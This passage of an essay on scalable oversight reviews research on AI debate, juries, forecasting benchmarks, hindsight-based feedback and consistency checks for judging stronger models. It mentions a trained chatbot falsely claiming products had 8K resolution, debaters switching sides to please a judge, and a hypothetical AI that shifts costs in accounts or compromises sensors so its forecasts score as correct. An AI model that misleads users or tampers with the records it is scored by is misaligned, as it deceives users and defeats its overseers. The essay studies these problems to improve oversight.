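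The difficulty is worse on contested questions because experts may also disagree about the overlaps. A nineteenth-century physicist could have cited many successful experiments on light waves in favour of the aether. He would probably have counted them as separate pieces of evidence, since hardly anyone then doubted that a wave needs a medium.

### Judges who already have a view

Several recent experiments test debate on judges with prior opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They used 121 claims about the disease, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The judges said whether a claim was true, took part in three rounds of debate or single-adviser consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again.

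| Share of correct judgements | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after | Debate's advantage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15 points |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 5 points, not significant |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Among mainstream judges, about half of its advantage over consultancy came from the harm consultancy did. When judges in either group started with the right answer and the consultant, who had no opponent, argued against it, the judges kept their answer only 49% of the time. They gave up wrong answers more often (75% of the time) when the consultant argued for the truth, so they were not simply credulous.

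Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering "50%", and 0.335 after consultancy.

It is less clear how much the experiment shows about people with mistaken beliefs. The two groups began with almost the same accuracy, because a person's general attitude to COVID-19 doesn't reliably predict whether they will judge a specific claim correctly. For example, someone who firmly believes in masks may resist the true claim that cloth ones are worse. The 896 sessions also came from only 68 people, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

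Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose topics on which most people have weak opinions, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. They collected 507 human judgements across several set-ups. In the basic set-up, a person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

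The rise after debate is statistically significant, but it probably overstates how much debate helped. These judges started below 50%, so if they had ignored the debate and guessed again at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and that increase alone is more than half of the gain. The nine-point gap between the groups afterwards could also well be due to chance, because the percentages imply only about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group.

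AI judges gave mixed results. The table shows how several performed when researchers had not assigned them a belief.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% (significant) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant) |

Most of these models could already answer correctly, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about a topic, debate lowered its accuracy slightly, from 13% to 8%. But the instructions also told it to change its mind if the arguments were good enough, and this conflict may have confused it. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges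 scored 78.5% after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

Both experiments graded judges against established answers. Experts labelled the COVID-19 claims after checking them against journal articles. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources such as NASA, though no specialist checked the finished list. The experiments therefore test whether debate helps biased or uninformed judges reach an answer that is already known, not what it does when experts disagree. Carro and colleagues say they faced a dilemma because topics on which people have strong beliefs often lack an objective answer to grade against.

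Their list may still include disputed statements. For example, it treats the claim that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs" as true. Whether a specialist would agree depends on what she counts as an organ, and a judge who said no might have been marked wrong only for defining the word differently.

### Whether a jury would help

A debater may be able to exploit one judge's weak points. Voudouris and colleagues argue that juries could protect against this kind of judge hacking, especially if their members differ from one another. But a majority vote preserves any bias the jurors share.

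*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how shared mistakes reduce the benefit of adding judges. If K judges are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r, the variance of their average error is proportional to (1 + (K − 1)r) / K, so they are equivalent to K / (1 + (K − 1)r) independent judges. When r is 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, seven are equivalent to 1.75, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. In the paper's tests, AI models judged whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best jury of three 89.61%, because the top models mostly made the same mistakes.

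Human juries look more promising. Carro and colleagues grouped answers they had already collected from individual human judges and calculated each group's vote, giving confident members more weight. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In groups that talked after reading the debate, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

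Discussion sometimes made AI panels less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers gave some copies a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. Requiring the panel to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels in which the majority held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. When no consensus was required, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7%.

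Panels of different models did better. In panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were more likely to abandon wrong answers than correct ones. The researchers also gave the judges on these panels different personal backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Using seven judges instead of three made no reliable difference.

For a contested question, this suggests choosing jurors who are likely to make different mistakes. Five economists from one department may be little more reliable than one. But a jury from rival schools of thought will often split, and the verdict may then depend on how many members of each school the organisers invited. If an answer key existed, the organisers could check which school was more accurate and weight the votes accordingly.

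### Debates on moral questions

A year before their study of human judges, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested debate on questions without agreed answers in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and controversial questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four AI models for their views several times, in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which all four gave stable answers. The models then debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner.

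The researchers could not measure how often the judge was right, but they could see that it usually picked the same side of a question whoever argued for it. When both debaters spoke at the same time, the judge chose its more frequent answer to a question 84.5% of the time, compared with about 58% for a judge flipping a coin 24 times per question. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs had a large influence. But some of the dilemmas have one side that is much easier to defend, so a fair judge who kept choosing that side could also produce this figure.

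The debaters were more persuasive when they defended views they had said they held. The researchers take this as support for the idea behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that language models learn from similar texts and may share many opinions, so a debater who argues for its own view may often be telling the judge what the judge already thinks. The researchers can't rule this out because they did not measure the judge's beliefs in advance. When GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing who believed what, it rated those *against* a model's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

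Some of the results are worrying for the use of debate on such questions. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more often in nearly every pairing. When a model could choose its side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with it, it often switched to the judge's side. Researchers could use an answer key to measure how much these effects reduce accuracy on factual questions, but on a moral question the verdict may give no sign that a debater changed sides to please the judge.

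### Experts who argued for months

All the judges so far were laypeople or AI models, and most heard only a few short speeches. The Forecasting Research Institute studied what happens when well-informed people argue for much longer. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term forecasting questions. They estimated the risk that various disasters would kill large numbers of people or wipe out humanity, explained their reasoning, and tried to persuade one another, with prizes as an incentive.

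The superforecasters and experts wrote millions of words but hardly converged. According to the institute's 2023 report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, their largest disagreement was about AI. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high.

The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive format, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, worked together for about eight weeks in 2023 to find out why they disagreed, a method psychologists call adversarial collaboration. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was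 0.12%.

The studies differ in too many ways to show that argument works on laypeople and fails on experts. The participants in the institute's projects may already have known the best arguments on the other side, while Carro and colleagues' judges were reading about unfamiliar topics. The lack of movement in opinion also doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly, because people who have thought about a question for years should change their minds less after another month of discussion than people who are new to it. Nobody knows yet which group was closer to the truth, so we don't know whether more convergence would have been an improvement.

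The adversarial collaboration also shows the limits of splitting a question, even when the people doing it know the subject well. Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected that learning the answer to one of the best questions would close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. They had found small questions with clear answers, as debate requires, but most of their disagreement did not depend on those answers.

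Some of the disagreement was about timing. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a median estimate of 30% and the concerned group gave 40%. A judge who heard only their arguments about 2100 might think the two groups had completely different views of what AI could do, when much of their dispute was about how soon the harm would happen.

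## Tests on questions whose answers arrive later

The two groups who argued about AI risk for eight weeks could not find out which of them was right, but some of the questions they wrote will resolve by 2030. Researchers can ask people to supervise an AI system on such questions before anyone knows the answers, record their verdicts, and mark them when the answers arrive. Events will settle the answers, so researchers can include questions that experts disagree about. The model also can't have read the answers in its training text.

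### How to score a supervisor

Suppose two copies of an AI system forecast whether a government will fall by March. One gives a probability of 70% and the other 30%, each with an explanation. A supervisor who knows much less about the country reads both explanations, perhaps after a debate, and says which forecast she trusts more. In April, researchers can check which forecast was closer to the outcome.

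Researchers usually mark forecasts with the Brier score, on which lower is better:

- A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- A forecast of 80% for an event that doesn't happen scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Forecasters do best on average by saying what they believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while 60% and 80% both score a worse 0.22.

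A single event is weak evidence of the supervisor's skill. If the government has a 70% chance of falling, a forecast of 30% will still score better than a forecast of 70% three times in ten, so even a supervisor who always spots the better forecast will look right only 70% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 50 independent questions like this to tell her from someone who flips a coin. If the two forecasts are 60% and 40%, it takes about 200. If she also spots the better forecast only three times out of four, she will look right 55% of the time, and it takes about 800. Adding more supervisors doesn't help much, because they would all be judging the same events.

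Researchers also need to know how well she would have done by copying the AI's answers, because a person can become more accurate by talking to a good model without checking anything it says, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiments.

### Judgement against hindsight

Cotra suggested a version of this test for models that are better than every human expert, where sandwiching no longer works. In her example, researchers train one model to pick stocks using feedback from hedge fund analysts, who get whatever help the oversight method provides. They train a second model on which stocks actually went up over a year. If the first model picks stocks about as well as the second, the assisted analysts have probably drawn out most of what the model can do.

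The comparison resembles the one in weak-to-strong training, with hindsight setting the ceiling. But hindsight is a noisy training signal, especially for stocks. A share can rise after a foolish bet or fall after a sensible one, so the second model will learn partly from luck, and the ceiling may be too low. Cotra also suggested replacing the analysts with ordinary people who get the same help. If the method works, the two groups should produce similar models, because their own expertise should hardly matter.

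A shopping experiment comes fairly close to her comparison. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers who could not see all of a product's features. An AI model played the customer. It rated one chatbot's advice straight after the conversation, as in ordinary RLHF, and the other's only after learning how the purchase had turned out, for example whether the television had the 8K resolution the customer needed. The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people recruited online.

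| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating straight after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The true benefit is −1 if the customer buys a product that doesn't meet her requirement and 0 if she buys nothing. If the product meets her requirement, the benefit is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. People rated both chatbots about equally at first, so these ratings barely showed that one chatbot was bad for customers. In one example, that chatbot claimed two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

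During training, an AI model simulated the outcomes so that nobody had to wait for them. The model did not see the conversation, so a chatbot could not earn a better rating by making the customer too optimistic. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulation is inaccurate. That seems right, but an inaccurate simulation can still reward bad advice. It is easy to simulate whether a television has a certain feature, but much harder to simulate an economy after a tax cut. If the simulator assumes that tax cuts pay for themselves, advice to cut taxes will look excellent in simulated hindsight.

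### AI forecasters in 2026

Forecasting now suits such tests because AI systems may forecast as well as the best humans. ForecastBench, a public ranking, takes "market" questions from prediction markets and similar sites, and automatically generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, according to Epoch AI. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system had also become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

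On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting competition, open to anyone, with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author has worked with an AI forecasting company, describes such results as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

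Metaculus also compares a team of its professional forecasters directly with a team of the best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores against the professionals, where 0 is a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score | Did the professionals win significantly? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
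| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is practically a tie. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

ForecastBench's evidence on superforecasters is weaker than its evidence on AI systems. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that superforecasters last took part in 2024 and that AI systems now answer different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical adjustment to account for this, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It plans a new round with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that, with several AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by luck.

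Copying may be a bigger problem. A system that sees a market's current price can score well on the question by repeating it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market forecasts it had been shown. *The copier line*, an analysis of the ranking from August 2026, corrects for running 527 tests and finds that no entrant beat the market price it was given. This is the same problem as expert imitation, except that the system imitates a crowd. Even if such a system ranks high, it adds little for a supervisor who already has the market price.

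Despite these doubts, AI systems are close to the best humans on short-range questions. The rankings measure how well the systems forecast, but not whether a weaker forecaster could tell their good forecasts from their bad ones before the outcome is known.

### Telling good forecasts from bad ones beforehand

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead. Some used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Others used a version that the researchers had deliberately made worse by telling it to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

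The table shows three of the questions. The first two columns of figures show the error in each assistant's own forecast when the researchers asked it the question directly. The other columns show the average error, in standardised units, of the people who used each assistant.

| Question | Good assistant's own forecast | Bad assistant's own forecast | People's error: control | People's error: good assistant | People's error: bad assistant |
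|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants and refugees reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| All six questions | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The good assistant's own forecasts were better on all six questions, but the people who used it did no better overall than those who used the bad one. People may have noticed the bad advice and corrected for it. On the question about flights, the bad assistant's users made the smallest errors of any group, so they can't simply have copied its forecast. But on the one about migrants, where the bad assistant's forecast was nearly six times the true number, its users did hardly better than the control group.

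The tie also depends heavily on the Bitcoin question. Without it, the average error was 0.40 for users of the good assistant, 0.47 for users of the bad one and 0.67 for the control group, and all these differences are significant. Schoenegger and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. More importantly, each person saw only one assistant, and the main measure was the accuracy of their own forecasts. The experiment therefore shows how much bad advice harms people's forecasts, which only partly shows whether they recognise the advice as bad.

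Supervisors can also look for clues to a forecast's accuracy in the forecaster's explanation. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) tests how well such clues predict accuracy, using more than 55,000 forecasts that people made and explained in writing during a large tournament. A language model gave each explanation sixty scores, and the researchers combined them into the measure that best predicted accuracy. This measure had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, clearly higher than that of older text-analysis tools. It was better at identifying people likely to do badly than at identifying the best forecasters.

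A correlation of 0.19 means the explanations account for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Luck affects the score of any single forecast, so even a perfect judge of explanations would fall well short of 100%. Still, the result suggests that a supervisor can use explanations to reject some careless forecasts, but should be much less sure that she can pick the best of several competent ones. People wrote these explanations, and an AI system trained to sound convincing might leave fewer clues to the quality of its forecasts.

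In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), human and AI raters scored the reasoning in 170 AI forecasts on matters such as the choice of sources and whether the probability followed from the argument. Their scores differed on average by less than half a point out of four. This agreement is relevant to whether cheaper AI raters can replace human ones, but raters who agree may both have been misled by the same plausible argument.

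In a more direct test, researchers would show supervisors a sound forecast and a misleading one for the same open question, and count how often they preferred the sound one. Researchers could then add a debate or a critic and see whether supervisors preferred it more often. AI forecasters are now good enough to make this a realistic test of supervising a stronger system, and the main expense would be the several hundred questions it requires.

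### Questions from the past

Waiting is slow, so many researchers use events that have already happened. They give the AI only information from before the event and ask it to forecast the outcome, a method called pastcasting. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test with 1,907 resolved questions, which systems research using a frozen snapshot of the internet so they can't look up the answers. Researchers can score a forecast immediately and repeat the test as often as they like.

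The answer can still leak into the test. The event may appear in the model's training text, or a search engine may return a misdated article. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, discusses a system with a Brier score of 0.108 on resolved ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. At that rate, a forecast that drew on 20 results would have about a 28% chance of including at least one leak, if leaks were spread evenly. The system's lead over the superforecasters is so small that knowing the answers to three questions in a hundred would produce it. The system also forecast 64 markets that had not yet resolved, but these were too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market consensus.

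Pastcasting is even harder to use for testing human supervisors. A developer can give an AI a snapshot of old data and run it again as if nothing had happened since, but a person who remembers an election already knows who won. Researchers would have to choose events that the supervisors had never heard of, or use weaker AI models as supervisors. Both are reasonable for early experiments, but neither is quite the same as asking a minister to judge advice about next year.

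Most questions, past or future, also resolve quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that scientists don't want to wait fifty years for their results, nor gamblers for their winnings. Forecasts tend to be less accurate for more distant dates. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But 300 days is still short for decisions about pensions or nuclear waste.

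A good average record can also hide a field in which the usual methods fail. Astral Codex Ten notes that human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. One explanation is that they start from past rates of change, which works well for most subjects. Another is that these errors amount to a single large error, since progress on one AI task tends to come with progress on others.

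### The option nobody chose

A forecast of what will happen is often less useful to a decision-maker than a forecast of what her decision would change. Researchers can ask for a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a weak economy in 2027 if the Democrats win an election in 2026. But as Astral Codex Ten explains, voters might choose the Democrats because the economy is already weak, so the forecast could be accurate even if the election made no difference to the economy. In a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, though they have improved since then.

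FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a post by an AI forecasting company, proposes asking only about decisions where this problem is small. One person must make the decision soon, it must be hard to reverse, and the forecaster must have the full context. This is sensible because if the forecaster already knows everything the decision-maker knows, the decision reveals nothing more about the state of the world, and any difference between the two forecasts should come from the decision itself. But a forecaster rarely knows everything a minister knows, and no one can score the forecast for the rejected option.

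In a game, researchers can observe what happens under both options. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. A forecaster reads a report on the state of the game and answers questions about its future, and then the simulation continues. The researchers can also rerun the same situation with one thing changed to see what the change causes. This would suit a test of supervision in which two AI advisers recommend opposite strategies, a supervisor chooses between them, and the researchers play out both many times. One weakness is that Freeciv has fixed rules, while real governments face opponents who can invent new ones.

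Outside games, a randomised trial can supply the missing comparison, at least on average. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either an AI mentor based on GPT-4 or a standard business guide. After five months, the mentor had made no difference to revenue and profits on average. But it had raised them by about 15% for owners whose businesses had been doing well and lowered them by about 8% for those whose businesses had been doing badly, apparently because the struggling owners asked for help with harder problems.

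The losses are bad news for supervision, since the owners who most needed to recognise poor advice seem to have followed it. A survey of how helpful they found the mentor might never have revealed this. The trial worked because hundreds of similar businesses made similar decisions, so the owners without the mentor showed roughly how the others would have done without it. A country deciding whether to go to war has no such comparison group, and even in Kenya nobody knows what any particular owner would have earned without the mentor.

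### Research finished after the model's training

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes using scientific research that finished after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. This research contains difficult judgements whose results people now know, so the tests don't have to wait for answers. Researchers could give an AI the notes, code and early drafts of a completed project and see how well it continued the work. They could also ask non-experts to solve the same problem with AI help, and compare ways of reviewing the AI's output by how often the people using each one reached the correct result. Models with earlier cutoffs would be weaker, but researchers would have more finished work to choose from.

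The proposal would be most informative about contested questions if researchers also asked experts to predict each result in advance and kept the questions they disagreed on. Test-makers ordinarily discard such questions, but here an experiment later supplies the answer. That answer will sometimes be wrong, because some published results don't replicate. Failed projects are also less likely to be published, so a collection of finished papers would make bold ideas look more reliable than they are.

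Some evidence suggests that models can already predict results better than experts. Luo and colleagues (2024) gave neuroscientists and language models two versions of a paper's abstract, the real one and one with altered findings, and asked which was real. On average, the models chose correctly 81% of the time and the experts 63%. Part of the models' advantage could come from clues in the wording. But if most of it is real, neuroscientists are now worse than the models at such questions, and researchers can use the published findings to test how well neuroscientists supervise them.

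Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, compared experts' judgements of research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. In an earlier study, language technology researchers had rated ideas from an AI system as more novel than ideas from human experts, 5.64 against 4.84 out of 10. In the new study, 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours on one randomly assigned idea from either source and wrote a four-page paper about it. Other experts then rated the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

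The ratings of AI ideas fell significantly more than those of human ideas on all four measures: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. The first reviewers had therefore overrated the AI ideas more than the human ones, which is a bigger problem for supervision than overrating both equally. A developer who trained a model on those first ratings would have rewarded it for ideas that sounded good.

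The study is small, and the ideas came from a 2024 system, so it shows little about how good AI ideas are now. Its second set of ratings are also expert opinions. Seeing results probably improved those opinions, but reviewers of finished papers also disagree a great deal, as the NeurIPS experiments showed. Researchers could still use this design to test whether a method of supervision helps reviewers predict the later ratings from the idea alone.

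### Outcomes that come too late or can't be trusted

A supervisor needs to know whether advice is good before she acts on it. If a government has followed a disastrous plan for ten years, a bad score for its oversight method comes too late to prevent the harm. This is a strong argument against supervising important decisions by waiting to see what happens, but a weaker one against experiments, because researchers can score a method on hundreds of low-stakes questions this year and use it on a high-stakes one next year. They would still be relying on the method to work as well on the high-stakes question as on the others.

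A strongly superhuman system could also change the outcome, or at least the record of it. Suppose a company rewards an AI for accurate forecasts of its profits and also lets it run the accounts. The AI can predict a profit of ten million and then move costs into next year until the accounts show that profit. In the example of the diamond in the vault, the camera showed a perfect picture of a fake. If the people who score a forecast rely on cameras that are fooled in the same way, they will mark a false forecast as correct.

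Researchers can reduce this risk by getting results from sources the system can't reach and by asking about events it has no means of influencing. Questions about earthquakes are safer in this respect than questions about company profits. But publishing a forecast can itself influence events. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money. It is also hard to list everything that a much more intelligent system could influence.

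Cotra accepted much of this objection. She found the idea of training superhuman models entirely on medium- and long-run outcomes frightening, partly because such systems might eventually compromise the sensors that measure the outcomes. She still thought hindsight could be useful in research, for checking whether assisted human judgement gets the best out of a model. This seems the right way to use it, because today's forecasting systems can't bring about most of the election results and prices they predict, so the outcomes are good evidence about who judged well. Researchers need to run the test before systems can bring those outcomes about, since the outcomes would then no longer be good evidence.

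## Tests that need no agreed answer

An election result shows how accurate a forecast was, but no future event will settle whether people have free will. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that don't require knowing the right answer. They can search for contradictions between a system's answers, judge its arguments instead of its conclusions, ask specialists which answers are definitely wrong, or compare its account of a dispute with what experts think. Each method catches only some errors.

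### Contradictions

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a government will fall this year. In a separate conversation, it gives a 45% chance that the government will survive the year. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. A supervisor who knows nothing about the country can see that the two estimates can't both be right.

Someone could also make money from the mistake. Given its probabilities, the model should be willing to pay $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if the government falls, and $45 for one that pays $100 if it survives. It would spend $115 on the two tickets, but only one can pay out, so it would lose $15 either way. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes avoiding such sure losses as the classical requirement for a set of probabilities.

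The contradiction doesn't show which number is wrong. If 70% is right, the other forecast should be 30%, and if 45% is right, the first should be 55%. Both could also be badly wrong. The obvious repair is to take 7.5 points off each, giving 62.5% and 37.5%. This improves the combined Brier score for the two questions by about 0.01, whether or not the government falls. But if 70% was right, the repair leaves a supervisor who only wanted to know whether the government would fall with a worse forecast.

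Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using such contradictions to test systems that are better than people. They began with Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If there are no pawns on the board and castling is impossible, turning the board around doesn't change who is winning, so the score should stay the same. Among 200,000 such positions, the score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, the program put its winning chances at 68% and recommended a move, but after that move it put them at 0%. A beginner could see that one of the two evaluations was wrong, but not which one.

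The same idea works in law, where people often dispute the correct decision. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse record. We can tell that these decisions are inconsistent without knowing whether the suspects deserved bail.

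The researchers also tried to make GPT-4 a more consistent forecaster. At first, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of pairs. This fell to 2.9% when they told it to consider both versions of a question before answering. But large differences between its answers to reworded questions became more common, rising from 12.5% of cases to 17.3%, so the improvement may have been limited to the check the model was told about.

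A model can pass more easily if both questions are in one conversation, since it can choose the second number to fit the first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats consistency within one conversation as a weaker requirement than consistency across separate conversations.

### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

If more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, researchers could compare forecasters today on questions about 2050. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested for this link using ten rules of probability and questions whose answers were already known. Under one rule, for conditional forecasts, the chance of an early election multiplied by the chance that the government loses if there is one should equal the chance that both happen.

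The table shows how strongly forecasters' inconsistency correlated with their Brier scores. A positive number means more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Results on the conditional check tracked accuracy very well, but on the news questions, forecasters that did better on the simplest check tended to be less accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited selection of forecasters, and they note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that removing contradictions makes a forecaster more accurate. When they corrected a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy did not reliably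 improve. A model that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including the one that requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%.

Newer forecasters still give inconsistent probabilities. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with access to web search. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 points (the root-mean-square error), so the 15 points in the example above are not unusual. The researchers also compared several ways to fix this inconsistency.

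| Method | Change in violations of "these should add up to 100%" | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A small model, trained on past outcomes, that reads the forecaster's reasoning | −86% | −9.3% |
| Average of ten forecasts for the same question | −42% | −6.6% |
| Nearest set of consistent numbers | −100% | −2.8% |
| A language model without special training | −100% | +4.0% |

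The last method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate than before. The first method produced the most accurate forecasts, but it needed the forecaster's reasoning, without which the improvement shrank to 2.7%, and a supply of questions with known outcomes to learn from. A consistency check alone provides neither, and nobody has such a supply of questions for ethics or philosophy.

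A model can be consistent and wrong. If it gives a 10% chance to every event that deserves 90%, and vice versa, its probabilities for an event and its opposite will still add up to 100%. More realistically, a model that has learned only one school of economics may never contradict itself, because it applies the same mistaken theory everywhere. A physicist in 1850 could have held consistent beliefs about light that all depended on the aether, which does not exist.

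In ethics, people may also disagree about what counts as a contradiction. Suppose a model says that you should divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but that you should not push a man off a bridge to stop it. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter will call this inconsistent, since one person dies and five survive in both cases. Someone who thinks it matters how you cause a death will say that the cases are different. Researchers can still use the method without an agreed answer, but they need a rule that both sides accept about which cases are alike, for example that changing the man's name shouldn't change the answer.

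### Arguments instead of conclusions

It is hard to say whether utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total well-being, is the right moral theory, but it is easier to judge a particular objection to it. One objection is that the theory breaks down when amounts of well-being are infinite. If the theory's defender has said that she is discussing only finite cases, the objection is nearly irrelevant, and people who disagree about utilitarianism can agree on that.

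Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on this idea. It contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. People wrote some of the critiques and language models wrote about half. Human raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 in seven ways.

| Rating | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
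| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out exactly what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
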